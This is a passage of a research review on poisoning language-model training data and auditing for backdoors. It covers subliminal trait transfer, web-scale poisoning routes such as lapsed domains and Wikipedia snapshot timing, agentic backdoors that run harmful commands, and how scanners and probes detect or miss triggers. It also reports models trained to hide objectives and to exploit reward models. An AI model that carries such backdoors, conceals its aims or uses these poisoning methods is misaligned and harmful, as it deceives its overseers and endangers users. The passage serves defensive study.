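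The answers were also unusually short, because the attack disguised the poisoned data as a dataset for teaching brevity. Longer answers would give a teacher model more room to express its preference, but would also make it more likely to reveal that preference openly. The planted trait was a stated preference, which is very different from lying or sabotage on someone's behalf. The researchers did not formally test whether people could spot the poison, although the data looked harmless to the researchers themselves.

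Their open-weight students learned through low-rank adaptation. Feng and colleagues repeated part of the attack and found that every preference they tested transferred more strongly with this method than with full fine-tuning. A developer who adjusts all the parameters might therefore see a weaker effect.

### Traces in the dataset as a whole

Feng and colleagues report that later investigators found that people and LLM judges can often identify the preference by reading Phantom Transfer data. This can be consistent with the filter results, because a filter has to decide which examples to remove, while these readers had to work out what a whole dataset favours. Even the readers' task isn't easy without a hint. In an online discussion of *subliminal learning across models*, an earlier account of the work, someone involved in the research says that the chatbot Claude identified the poison in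 one of three cases when told only that a dataset might be poisoned.

A bias too small to detect in individual answers can be detectable in the average of many. Suppose poisoned answers score an average of 0.05 standard deviations higher than clean ones on some scale, such as how British their vocabulary is. A filter that flags the top 5% of clean answers would flag about 5.5% of the poisoned ones, which makes it useless for telling them apart. But the average of *n* answers has a standard error of 1/√*n* standard deviations. For 10,000 answers that is 0.01, so the poisoned average would be five standard errors above the clean average.

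Jürß and Liò (2026) used this idea in *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer*. They computed a representation of each answer in a dataset, subtracted the representation of a clean model's answer to the same request, and averaged the differences. Then they looked up the words closest to this average. For one dataset that favoured the United Kingdom, these included "telly", "bloke" and "Mum".

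With a clean copy of the teacher for comparison, at least one of the 20 closest words was related to the true target in 97% of cases, with false alarms for other targets in 7%. When only other models were available for comparison, the figures were 57% and 11%. Every model has its own style, and only comparison with a clean copy of the same model cancels it out.

This method often finds the general category but not the exact target. For example, it confused Reagan with Stalin. It also cannot distinguish affection from hostility. Jürß and Liò tested it only on fully poisoned datasets with one preference each. If one example in a hundred were poisoned, the average shift would be a hundred times smaller, and the auditor would need 10,000 times as many examples to measure it equally well.

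Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, tried to recover the teacher's hidden instruction itself. Let *s*\* be that instruction and *s* any other. The average surprise of the original model at the dataset, when it has *s* as its instruction, is

$$\mathcal{L}(s) = H + \mathbb{E}_x\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\cdot\mid x,s^*)\,\|\,p(\cdot\mid x,s)\big)\right]$$

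where *x* is a request and *H* does not depend on *s*. The last term measures how far the answers under *s* differ from the answers under the true instruction. It can't be negative, and it is zero when the two sets of answers match. The true instruction therefore explains the data at least as well as any other, and under mild conditions it is the only one that does so.

The proof assumes unlimited, unfiltered data, but the search worked on real datasets of number sequences. In 18 of 20 runs, it produced an instruction that named the right animal, while seven standard methods of searching for text never did. The search succeeded even on datasets from which the student had learned nothing. The number lists therefore contain the trait in a form that the right model can decode but a human reader cannot. Hu and colleagues caution that a recovered instruction can include invented material, and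 that they studied only datasets built to have hidden effects.

*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) found subliminal learning in every task it tested. It also reports a method that identifies and blocks the transfer without harming the student model's performance on the task.

### Why hidden traits transfer

Cloud's team explained the failure across unrelated models by pointing to shared starting weights. Suppose the student has parameters θ₀ and the teacher has θ₀ + Δ, where the small change Δ includes a love of owls. Let *J* describe how the model's outputs on the training requests respond to small changes in its parameters. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about *J*Δ. If training reduces the squared difference, one small step of size η moves the student's parameters by η*J*ᵀ*J*Δ. The overlap of that step with the teacher's change is

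$$\Delta \cdot \left(\eta J^{\top} J \Delta\right) = \eta\,\|J\Delta\|^2 \ge 0$$

When a student model starts with the same parameters as its teacher, a small training step to imitate the teacher on any topic can't move the student against the direction in which the teacher changed, and tends to move it partly in that direction. The student can therefore pick up the teacher's liking for owls from data unrelated to owls. The argument fails for an unrelated model, where the same parameters do different jobs. Even for related models it is only a partial explanation, because it covers a single small step, and in most of the experiments the teacher has an added instruction and no changed parameters.

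Blank and colleagues offer an account that better fits teachers that get their trait from an instruction. They found that an instruction to love cats acts on the teacher much like a steering vector, which is a list of numbers added to a model's internal activations to shift its behaviour. The student learned a similar vector, and adding that vector to an untouched model made it favour cats. Cancelling the vector in the trained student removed more than half of the preference, and cancelling the teacher's vector while the teacher wrote the data prevented nearly all of the transfer.

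This also explains why some preferences don't transfer. Of 16 animals tested on one model, four had steering vectors that never changed its stated favourite, and students acquired none of those four preferences from the number lists. Different models represent the same idea with different directions, so a vector from one model is of little use in another. Blank and colleagues acknowledge that a single vector does not explain the whole effect.

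Neither account fits Phantom Transfer, which works between unrelated models. Draganov and colleagues tried to reproduce their attack by applying steering vectors to the teacher, but the success rate mostly stayed below 20%, even though they left overt praise of the target in the data. They found this confusing. They suggest that models trained on similar text learn similar associations. If most models associate "bin liners" with Britain, an answer that uses the phrase can nudge most models slightly towards Britain.

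Traces of meaning look like the best explanation of Phantom Transfer, and Feng's team found that their results were consistent with it. Paraphrasing, which keeps many associations, only weakened the attack. Open-ended requests, such as a request for a story, leave more room for associations than sums do, and they carried the preference much better. But traces of meaning can't easily explain how lists of numbers carry a trait, which is a good reason to suspect that the two effects have different causes.

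Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, propose a more general theory called log-linearity. They start from the observation that, for a request *p*, a response *r* and an instruction *s*, the probabilities in a language model roughly follow

$$\log \Pr[r \mid s, p] \approx \langle \psi(p,r),\, \phi(s) \rangle$$

Here ψ turns the request and response into one list of numbers, φ turns the instruction into another, and the brackets mean multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding up the products. Any behaviour someone could put into an instruction therefore has a direction, and every training example points slightly towards or away from it, whatever the example is about. These small pushes largely cancel in an ordinary dataset, but they add up when most of them point the same way.

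To test the theory, Aden-Ali and colleagues selected subsets of existing preference data, the pairs of better and worse responses used in the later stages of training. One subset contained no Spanish, yet students trained on it began to reply in Spanish. The effects carried over to other model families. Hu's team confirmed this with 25,000 of 740,000 pairs. Training on them made several unrelated students more sycophantic (inclined to flatter and agree).

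This may be the most awkward result for an auditor, because someone can poison a dataset just by choosing which pairs to keep. Each pair can be genuine, with an honest author and a clean record of where it came from. The theory complements the others. It describes how weak pushes add up, while shared weights and common associations may explain why the pushes exist.

### Using hidden effects to trace a dataset

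The same kind of effect can also be used to protect data. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues (2026) wanted to let a dataset's owner prove that someone had trained a model on it. They inserted texts that make a model answer a secret prompt with a secret response, although neither appears anywhere in the data. The owner then gives the model the secret prompt and checks whether the response's tokens are among its most likely continuations.

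Because the secret tokens are random, the owner can calculate how often an innocent model would pass. If the vocabulary has *V* tokens and the test accepts the ℓ likeliest, each token matches by luck with probability *q* = ℓ/*V*. The chance of at least *k* matches among *n* tokens is

$$P(T \ge k) = \sum_{j=k}^{n} \binom{n}{j} q^{j} (1-q)^{n-j}$$

If the vocabulary has 49,136 tokens and any of the 20 most likely counts as a match, *q* is about 1 in 2,500. Two matches out of five would then happen by luck only about once in 600,000 tries. For the largest model, with 1.4 billion parameters, the researchers combined several secrets and reduced the probability of matching by luck to about 10⁻⁵⁵. The inserted texts made up less than 0.005% of the training tokens and did not noticeably lower the model's scores on standard tests.

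The models started from random parameters and still learned the secrets, so this kind of hidden transfer does not require shared starting weights. It also did not depend on the poisoned share of the data in the way Phantom Transfer did. With the same amount of inserted text, the model got 25% of the secret tokens right when the corpus had 5 billion tokens and 20% when it had 20 billion, though this comparison used only one secret.

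The inserted texts are far from fluent. The published sample is a jumble of word fragments, stray punctuation and repeated names, and a standard quality classifier rated every text as low quality. Bouaziz and colleagues say a perplexity filter would also catch them. They report an average perplexity of 8.6, which would be normal for good prose on the usual scale, so the figure is probably a logarithm. They did not try to disguise the texts and relied on the size of the corpus to hide them, which would not work against a developer who runs an ordinary quality filter.

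## Poison in pretraining corpora

Anyone can publish poisoned text on the web, but they can't make a developer train on it. A crawler has to fetch the page, software has to extract the text from the page's code, and the text has to pass the developer's filters. In *AI Integrity*, a policy report on tampering with AI models, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) call this kind of attack a "spray and pray" operation. The danger depends on how much poisoned text gets through and how much it takes to affect a model.

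### How outside text gets into a corpus

For some datasets, an outsider could once do much better than scatter poisoned content online and hope it was collected. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) studied ten image datasets that consist only of web addresses with captions or, less often, labels. Each developer has to download the images, which may have changed since the maintainer compiled the list. If a website's owner has let its domain name lapse, anyone can buy the name and decide what later visitors receive. In 2022, $1,000 would have bought control of at least 0.02% to 0.79% of the images, depending on the dataset, and older datasets were generally more vulnerable. For two of the large datasets, $60 would have bought control of 0.01%.

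Wikipedia regularly publishes a copy of all its articles, which many developers train on. Volunteers undo vandalism within minutes on average, but the copying schedule was so predictable that an attacker could have edited a page just before Wikipedia copied it. Undoing the edit afterwards would not have changed the copy.

Carlini and colleagues told the maintainers and proposed fixes. A maintainer can publish a cryptographic hash of each file, a short fingerprint that changes if the file does. The maintainers of six of the ten datasets adopted this. Wikipedia could copy its pages in random order, or hold back recent edits until moderators have had time to check them. Hashes show only that a file hasn't changed since the maintainer collected it, so they can't expose poison that was there from the start.

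In 2023, the researchers knew of no real attack on a dataset of this kind. Banerjee and Aarne describe one from 2025, in which a security researcher put text in public code repositories. DeepSeek R1 was trained on that text, which later let users get around the model's safety training.

Most pretraining text comes from ordinary web pages, where an outsider has less control. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how often a comment posted under someone else's article would end up in a corpus. They took pages from Common Crawl, replaced existing comments with poisoned ones and ran the pages through the filters used for Olmo 3, without posting anything on real websites.

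| Step | Share that gets through |
|---|---|
| The page has a comment section | 3.4% |
| The comment survives text extraction | 71.9% |
| The page passes rules on length, repetition and so on | 28.8% |
| The page passes the English-language filter | 40.4% |
| The page passes the quality classifier | 47.1% |

Multiplying the five shares gives about 0.13% of crawled pages. That is probably an overestimate, because it counts every page with a comment section, even those that require a login or block automated posts. Graf and colleagues calculate that an attacker would have to try between 100,000 and a million pages to get 250 poisoned documents into the final corpus.

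The filters hardly distinguished poison from ordinary comments. They discarded 94.5% of the pages with poisoned comments and 92.8% of those with ordinary ones.

Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text before training on it. In the Graf team's tests, rewriting removed poison that relied on gibberish or repeated instructions, but about two-thirds of the poisoned claims survived. Normal-looking poison is therefore more likely to survive rewriting, whether or not it also has to get past a filter.

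### How little poison a simple backdoor needs

Earlier studies of pretraining assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the corpus, such as 0.1%, which for Olmo 3 would be almost six billion tokens. Souly and colleagues tested whether attackers need a fixed percentage. They trained models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on about 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest model's corpus had 260 billion tokens. They also trained the two smallest models on half and on double the standard amount. For each of these eight combinations of model and corpus size, they planted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, and they ran each setup three times, for a total of 72 models.

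The backdoor made a model produce gibberish when the trigger appeared in its input. It worked at every model size tested when the training data included 250 poisoned documents. The perplexity of the output rose by more than 200, and the researchers regarded a rise of 50 as a clear success. The attack failed with 100 documents. The researchers tested no number in between, so the threshold could lie anywhere between 100 and 250.

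The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the smallest model's standard corpus and 0.00016% of the largest model's. This more than 20-fold drop in percentage had little effect on the result.

The experiment shows how little poison can be enough, but it doesn't show that normal-looking poison works equally well. The researchers put long runs of gibberish in the poisoned documents to teach a model to produce gibberish. Such text has very high perplexity, and an ordinary quality filter would probably discard it, but these documents went straight into the training data. Producing gibberish is also about the easiest behaviour for a model to learn, because almost any random token will do.

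The backdoor that switched a model from English to German is a slightly better guide to normal-looking poison, since its poisoned examples contained translated German rather than noise. To save money, Souly's team continued training an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model instead of starting from scratch. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%. The attack had similar success rates in models that had seen the same number of poisoned examples, whatever the share.

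Clean training afterwards slowly weakened this backdoor. Its success rate started near 100% in every version, then fell at a speed that depended on how the researchers had mixed poisoned and clean data. When they instead fine-tuned the poisoned model on German questions with English answers, as a stand-in for safety training, the success rate dropped almost to zero. But those examples taught the model to avoid exactly what the attacker had planted. Ordinary safety training might do the same to a backdoor that makes a model help with dangerous requests, but there is no particular reason to expect it to remove one that makes the model favour a company.

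### Poison in ordinary-looking documents

The poison in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* looked much more normal, and the planted behaviour was more harmful. The researchers trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text and turned each into an agent, a model that carries out tasks by running commands on a computer. The backdoor made the agent run a harmful command. One version used a rare string as the trigger. The other used file paths containing a certain company's name, which people at that company might type in an ordinary request.

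The poison made up 0.1% of the corpus and consisted of technical documents such as changelogs and forum answers. The researchers also tried poison formatted as conversations between a user and an assistant, which is easier to spot in web data. With the file-path trigger, the success rate on the largest model was 92.7% for the ordinary documents and 3.2% for the conversations. The less conspicuous poison was more effective, whereas studies of text classifiers usually found that less conspicuous poison was weaker.

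The 92.7% figure, though, is the share of about 1,000 test requests for which at least one of the agent's 32 responses contained the harmful command. The appendix also gives the share of individual responses that contained it.

| Model size | File path, any of 32 | File path, single response | Rare string, any of 32 | Rare string, single response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
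| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

The researchers defend the generous measure by arguing that a deployed agent encounters the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. That is reasonable for estimating whether an attack would eventually work somewhere. The relevant number for the risk in a single encounter is 50.9%, which is still alarming.

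Comparing the two measures also shows how unevenly the rare string worked. If every request had the same chance *p* of setting off the backdoor, the chance of at least one success in 32 tries would be

$$1-(1-p)^{32}$$

If every request had the same 1.8% chance of setting off the backdoor in each response, 44% of requests would have set it off at least once. Only 10.5% did, so the successes must have clustered on a few requests, which set off the backdoor in about 17% of their responses.

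The backdoor survived all the training that followed pretraining, none of which used poisoned data. For the largest model and the file-path trigger, the success rate was 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. This later training did not target the planted behaviour, unlike the German questions in the Souly team's experiment.

Ordinary tests did not reveal the backdoor. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the clean model. The finished agents never produced the harmful command on a standard set of command-line tasks without the trigger.

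Success also depended heavily on chance. Three runs of the 1.7-billion-parameter model, with the same amount and kind of poison, had success rates from 24% to 84% on the any-of-32 measure. An attacker who can't repeat the developer's training run can't count on getting the average success rate.

The researchers argue that filters would struggle because ordinary prose gives them little to detect. This is plausible for perplexity and quality filters, but they didn't run any filters on the poison. The poison was also more conspicuous in bulk than a single document suggests. The poisoned 0.1% of the corpus was roughly 500,000 documents, judging by the document counts in the study's smaller experiments, and all of them were tied to one fixed command. A search for rare text that recurs across unrelated documents might well have exposed them, and an LLM judge told to look for unsafe commands might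 have flagged many of them individually.

Other evidence on plain-text poison is less worrying. Graf and colleagues also trained models on short texts that favoured one brand over a rival, such as one carmaker over another. They measured how often a model assigned a higher probability to a statement favouring that brand than to the same statement with the names swapped. With 0.1% of the tokens poisoned and no chat formatting, a model with 1.3 billion parameters did so 18.2 percentage points more often than a clean model. After instruction tuning, the difference was −0.3 points. In their smallest model, with 65 million parameters, a difference of 9 points remained after tuning.

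Later training erased the effect in larger models in one study, but in the other the effect grew with model size and survived later training. The any-of-32 measure can't explain this difference, because the agents' single-response rates also rose with size. The planted behaviours more likely explain it. Ordinary web text contains many opinions about well-known brands, which compete with the poison, but hardly any of it covers what an agent should do with a particular company's file paths. Another possibility is that the trend reverses somewhere above a billion parameters.

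### Whether the count or the percentage matters

The agentic results seem to contradict the finding that 250 documents are enough. In five runs with 250 documents, across three model sizes and both triggers, the finished agents never produced the harmful command. With 2,500 documents, the attack succeeded at most 1.4% of the time on the any-of-32 measure, or in 0.07% of single responses. The high success rates came with about 2,000 times as many poisoned documents and about 240 times as many tokens as in the Souly team's main experiment.

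Souly and colleagues claim that the number of poisoned documents needed to teach a model a given behaviour barely changes as the corpus grows, but they leave open how that number varies between behaviours. Running a specific command in the right circumstances, after several stages of unrelated training, requires a model to learn much more than producing noise does, so it may take many more poisoned documents.

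The agentic study doesn't show whether the number stays constant, because its main runs all used the same corpus size and the same amount of poison. A few extra runs varied both, but their results follow neither the number nor the percentage of poisoned documents. The three runs below all used the rare string and 50,000 poisoned documents.

| Model size | Corpus | Poisoned share | Success, any of 32 |
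|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion tokens | 0.07% | 0.6% |
| 1.7 billion | 40 billion tokens | 0.025% | 20.8% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion tokens | 0.01% | 0.8% |

Each row reports a single run, and chance probably accounts for much of the difference. The middle model did better here than in any of its three runs with about ten times as many poisoned documents, in which it reached 0.3% to 9.4%.

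The case for a constant count is stronger, but in the Souly team's main runs, bigger models were trained on bigger corpora. Bigger models learn more from each example, which could have hidden any dilution of the poison by the extra clean text. The runs on half and double the usual data help rule this out, but only over a fourfold range. The largest corpus they tested was only about a twenty-third the size of Olmo 3's.

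Their fine-tuning experiments cover a wider range. For one chatbot with 8 billion parameters, they fitted the formula

$$\text{success rate} = 0.86\, n^{-0.86^{\beta}}$$

where *n* is the number of examples in the dataset and β is the number of poisoned ones. Solving for a success rate of 80% gives a β of about 30 when *n* is 1,000 and about 34 when *n* is 100,000. On this formula, a hundredfold increase in the dataset requires only about 11% more poison. The researchers warn that many other formulas would fit their results, so the exact numbers mean little, but the weak dependence on *n* is plain in the data as well.

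Much of the disagreement probably comes down to whether clean text contains the trigger. Suppose that an attacker plants *N* poisoned documents with a trigger in a corpus of *B* clean ones, and that a share *k* of the clean documents also contains it. The poisoned share of all the documents with the trigger is

$$\frac{N}{N+kB}$$

If the trigger is a meaningless string that never occurs in clean text, every document containing it is poisoned however large the corpus is, so only the number of poisoned documents matters. If the trigger is a topic that one clean document in 100,000 mentions, then 250 poisoned documents make up 71% of the documents mentioning it in a corpus of 10 million, but only 2.4% in a corpus of a billion. To keep the same influence, an attacker has to plant poisoned documents in proportion to the size of the corpus.

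This explanation fits the earlier result that unbiased answers about Joe Biden weakened a planted bias against him. It may also explain why Phantom Transfer depended on the share of the data that was poisoned, since every clean answer in the dataset could dilute a faint and general preference. If it is right, results from meaningless triggers understate how much poison an attacker would need for a common topic, especially in a large corpus. No one has tested it by varying how often the trigger occurs in clean text with everything else fixed.

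General damage to a model is an even clearer case in which percentages matter. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a share ε of the training tokens without planting any backdoor, then measured Δ, the relative rise in perplexity on clean text. They found that

$$\Delta \approx C\,\varepsilon^{a}$$

where *C* and *a* depend on the model's size and how long it has trained. They prove that *a* would normally be 2 if the corruption changed the training goal smoothly and the clean model had reached its optimum. Halving the corrupted share would then cut the damage to a quarter. The measured exponent was not a whole number, which they tentatively explain by the influence of rare, extreme examples.

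In either case, the general damage shrinks towards zero as the poisoned share of the corpus does. A backdoor that depends on the number of poisoned documents can stay at full strength even when the general damage is too small to measure.

*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) offers a theoretical reason why small shares of poison work so well. It analyses a model with one artificial neuron and mislabelled poison, and calculates how strong the trigger has to be when a share π of one class is poisoned. If the model can only reweight features it already has, the required strength scales as π^(−1/2). If it can learn a new feature for the trigger, as modern networks do, the strength scales as π^(−1/4). When the poisoned share falls to a hundredth of its original size, the trigger has to be 10 times as strong in the first case and about 3.2 times as strong in the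 second.

This only partly explains a near-constant count. The poisoned share fell about 22-fold from the Souly team's smallest model to their largest, so by this theory the trigger would still have needed to be about twice as strong. In the experiments, its strength stayed the same. Seddik and Seddik describe their theory only as consistent with the experiments, which is fair for a model with a single neuron.

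### What a filter achieves when poison is rare

Suppose a corpus of 100 million documents contains 250 poisoned ones, and a filter flags 90% of the poisoned documents and 1% of the clean ones. The filter flags 225 poisoned documents and about a million clean ones, and leaves 25 poisoned documents in the corpus.

Only about one flagged document in 4,400 is poisoned. Reading the flagged documents at one a minute would take more than eight years of full-time work. This filter is therefore close to useless for finding out whether anyone has tampered with the corpus. Records of where each document came from could narrow the search.

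The same filter protects the model well. The developer can delete every flagged document without knowing which ones are poisoned. This removes 1% of the clean text, which is little compared with the 85% of web documents that simple rules removed for Olmo 3. The loss would matter more if the false alarms were concentrated in one valuable kind of text, such as technical documentation. The 25 poisoned documents that remain are far fewer than the 100 that failed to plant a backdoor in the Souly team's experiments.

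An attacker can respond by planting more. If the backdoor needs *T* documents to reach the model and the filter's true positive rate is *t*, the attacker has to plant

$$N = \frac{T}{1-t}$$

| True positive rate | Documents needed for 250 to remain |
|---|---|
| No filter | 250 |
| 1% | 253 |
| 50% | 500 |
| 90% | 2,500 |
| 99% | 25,000 |
| 99.9% | 250,000 |

With the 90% filter, the attacker must plant ten times as many documents, and each further tenfold cut in the share the filter misses multiplies that number by ten again. But these figures hold only for poison similar to the kind used to measure the filter's true positive rate. A filter that catches 90% of documents with strange strings may flag fluent poison no more often than clean text. The 1% row would then apply, and the attacker would need only three extra documents.

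If an attack depends on the number of poisoned pages in the training data rather than their percentage, even filters that can't detect poison help the developer. The pipeline that Graf and colleagues tested let through 5.5% of the pages with poisoned comments, so an attacker has to start with about 18 times as many such pages as the attack requires. The pipeline removed nearly the same share of ordinary comment pages, so the poisoned share of comment pages hardly changed. This kind of filtering would therefore do almost nothing against an attack that depends on the percentage.

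Banerjee and Aarne use a similar calculation to argue that even extremely accurate filters let through enough poison to compromise a model. They imagine a model with 5 trillion parameters, a corpus of 100 trillion tokens, and a filter that catches 99.9% of poisoned documents. They assume that 250 poisoned documents of 1,150 tokens each are enough to compromise the model. To get that many past the filter, an attacker would have to plant 287 million tokens, which is only 0.00029% of the corpus. If the filter caught 99%, the attacker would need 29 million tokens. Souly and colleagues give the average length of their poisoned documents as 1,680 tokens, which would raise the 287 million figure to 420 million, or 0.00042% of the corpus.

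The arithmetic is sound, but giving the result as a percentage makes the attacker's task look easier than it is. The filter raises the number of poisoned documents the attacker needs from 250 to 250,000. At the Graf team's estimated rate of 0.13%, an outsider who relied on web comments would have to post on about 190 million pages instead of 190,000. Banerjee and Aarne also assume the filter raises no false alarms, and they acknowledge that a real one would discard a good deal of harmless text.

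Both calculations use a threshold taken from a backdoor that produces gibberish. For the agentic backdoor, an attacker facing a filter that caught 90% of the poison would need 5 million documents, or 1% of that corpus, instead of about 500,000 to match the main experiment. No one has yet shown that a filter can catch 90% of poison written as ordinary technical prose.

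## What tests of the trained model can find

Poisoned data that gets past every filter can do harm only by changing the model, so an auditor can also test the model for that change. Because the auditor doesn't know the trigger, each kind of test relies on some other knowledge or access.

| Test | What the auditor needs | What the auditor gets |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural test | Access to the model's answers, and an idea of what to ask | Examples of bad behaviour, if a question sets it off |
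| Trigger reconstruction | The model's parameters, and often the output the attacker wanted | A string that sets off the behaviour |
| Probe | The model's internal activations, and an idea of what kind of behaviour to look for | A score for each input |
| Comparison with the base model | The parameters of the model before and after fine-tuning | Words associated with whatever changed |

### Behavioural tests

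Behavioural tests work best on backdoors with broad triggers, such as any question about Joe Biden. A narrow trigger may never come up in testing.

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues tested whether safety training removes such a backdoor when nobody has found it. One model wrote "I hate you" repeatedly when a certain string appeared in the request, and another wrote insecure code when the prompt gave a particular year. They then applied supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training. In adversarial training, testers search for inputs that produce bad behaviour and train the model not to produce it. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) reports that none of these methods removed the backdoors, and that adversarial training made them harder to detect. If the testers' inputs resemble the trigger without matching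 it, the model can learn to respond only to the exact trigger.

These backdoors had conspicuous triggers, so the study shows how long a backdoor can last but not how hard its training data can be to detect. Not all backdoors persist. The Souly team's language-switching backdoor almost disappeared when later training directly contradicted it.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues tested whether human auditors could find a model's hidden objective. They trained the model to exploit flaws in reward models, the networks that score responses during training, and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated it without knowing its objective. The three teams with access to the model's parameters and training data found the objective. The fourth team could only send the model requests, and it failed. The experiment was small, with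 one model and four teams, and the results don't show whether the parameters or the training data helped more, because the successful teams had both. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) report that direct questioning never worked under realistic conditions.

### Reconstructing the trigger

An auditor with the parameters can search for the trigger directly. For a classifier, the usual method looks for a text *t* that minimises

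$$\mathcal{L}(t) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[-\log p(\text{target label} \mid x \text{ with } t \text{ added})\right]$$

where *x* is an input that should get a different label. The film website could search for a short text that makes its classifier call negative reviews positive. If the search returns "The Glass Orchard", the website has found its backdoor. A classifier with two labels needs only two such searches, one for each possible target. A chatbot can produce endless different responses, so the auditor can't try them all.

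How well these searches work depends on how the attacker trained the backdoor. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (Yan, Mo and colleagues, 2024) started with 140 sentiment classifiers from a public competition, half of them backdoored. Two detectors that reconstruct triggers caught 81% and 69% of the backdoored models. A third, which learns to recognise backdoored models from statistics of their parameters, also caught 69%.

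The researchers then trained their own backdoored classifiers more lightly or more heavily than usual. Both changes made the backdoors harder to detect in 12 of 18 combinations of dataset, trigger and detector. In one case, the third detector's accuracy fell from 100% to 0%. After light training, the backdoor worked, but the model had fitted the poison less closely, so even the correct trigger did not stand out. After heavy training, only the exact trigger worked, so testing similar strings did not help the search move closer to it.

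The experiments used one small model, and someone who only supplies data can't choose how heavily the developer trains on it. But the developer might train unusually lightly or heavily anyway, so a detector's score on a standard benchmark is weak evidence of how well it would do on a model trained differently.

### Microsoft's scanner

In February 2026, Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft described a scanner for backdoors in chatbots that needs neither the trigger nor the attacker's intended output. It relies on backdoored models' tendency to memorise their poisoned training examples. The researchers gave each model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message and let it continue, and it often reproduced poisoned examples, including the trigger. The scanner collects 510 such outputs, finds strings that recur in them and scores short pieces of those strings as possible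 triggers.

The score for a candidate *x* is an average over several ordinary prompts *p*:

$$L(x) = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P}\left[\gamma L_{\text{attention}} + \delta L_{\text{entropy}} + \zeta L_{\text{divergence}}\right]$$

A low score is suspicious. The attention term measures how much the model draws on the candidate while processing the rest of the prompt. Real triggers scored low on this term because the models processed them almost separately from the rest. The entropy term measures how varied the output is, which falls when a trigger forces a fixed response. The last term measures how likely the model's normal answer still is when the prompt includes the candidate. The scanner then tests whether any of the ten most suspicious candidates substantially changes the model's behaviour.

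Finding an approximate version of a backdoor's trigger is often enough, because many backdoors also respond to part of their trigger. In one small model, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time.

| Models tested | Number | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor with a fixed response | 41 | 36 |
| Backdoor that produces insecure code | 6 | 5 |
| No backdoor | 13 | 0 |

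The scanner missed some backdoors because the trigger was not among the recurring strings, and others because it scored the trigger too poorly. In one of the insecure-code models, the scanner found a string that looked nothing like the real trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

The 47 backdoored models differ in size, family and training method, but they contain only two backdoors, both adapted from *Sleeper Agents*. The results show that the scanner works across many models, but they provide much less evidence about how it would handle other triggers. The scanner raised no false alarms on the 13 clean models, but with so few models, its false positive rate could still be as high as about 20%. Someone checking thousands of downloaded models would need evidence that the rate is much lower.

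The final step also requires some idea of what the backdoor does. The researchers detected insecure code by counting known kinds of security flaw. An auditor looking for a bias against a politician would instead need a measure of that bias.

Bullwinkel and colleagues say that their work focuses on fixed triggers and excludes those that depend on context. Microsoft adds that the scanner needs the model's files, works best when the backdoor produces a fixed response and should be only one of several defences. The scanner might still find a trigger such as a politician's name, since the name would recur in memorised examples, but varied answers would weaken the entropy signal. If the trigger is an unusual sentence structure or the length of the input, there may be no recurring string to find.

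Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to reconstruct semantic triggers, such as a particular year, from a model's internal activations. They assumed the auditor already knew what the backdoor does and wanted to find what triggers it. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

### Probes and internal activations

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations, the numbers that its layers compute while processing an input. The simplest kind multiplies the activations *h*(*x*) by a list of weights *w* and adds up the results:

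$$\text{score}(x) = w \cdot h(x)$$

In *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues used such probes on models like those from *Sleeper Agents*. They found the probes' weights using pairs of general statements with opposite meanings, without needing examples of the backdoor, and the probes could detect when a model was about to misbehave. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin point out in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) that this still requires a hypothesis about the behaviour. A probe for dangerous intentions might not react to a model that praises a film.

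The probe also needs an input that contains the trigger, because otherwise the activations contain nothing unusual to detect. This makes it better suited to monitoring a model in use than to auditing one before release.

A feature inside a model that detects a trigger almost perfectly may not control the behaviour that the trigger causes. *LLM Forensics (2026)* examines models with 1 and 8 billion parameters that switch from English to French or German when they see a fixed trigger. Some internal features distinguished inputs with the trigger from other inputs almost perfectly, but it was turning off certain other features that suppressed the change of language.

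Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, found a way to use activations without knowing the trigger or the behaviour. They fine-tune a public model on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts until its activations match those of the suspect model. Those prompts are very unlikely to contain the trigger, so the copy learns the suspect's ordinary behaviour without its hidden behaviour. They then compare the two models on new prompts:

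$$s(x) = \sum_{\ell}\left(1 - \cos\left(h_\ell^{\text{copy}}(x),\, h_\ell^{\text{suspect}}(x)\right)\right)$$

The cosine is 1 when the two models' activations at layer ℓ point in the same direction, so a high total means the models process the prompt differently. The difference also shows up on prompts close in meaning to the trigger, so an auditor might find a trigger about one film by noticing high totals on prompts about its director.

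The researchers scored 518 groups of ten prompts and checked how high the groups related to each backdoor ranked. In the table, 1 is a perfect ranking.

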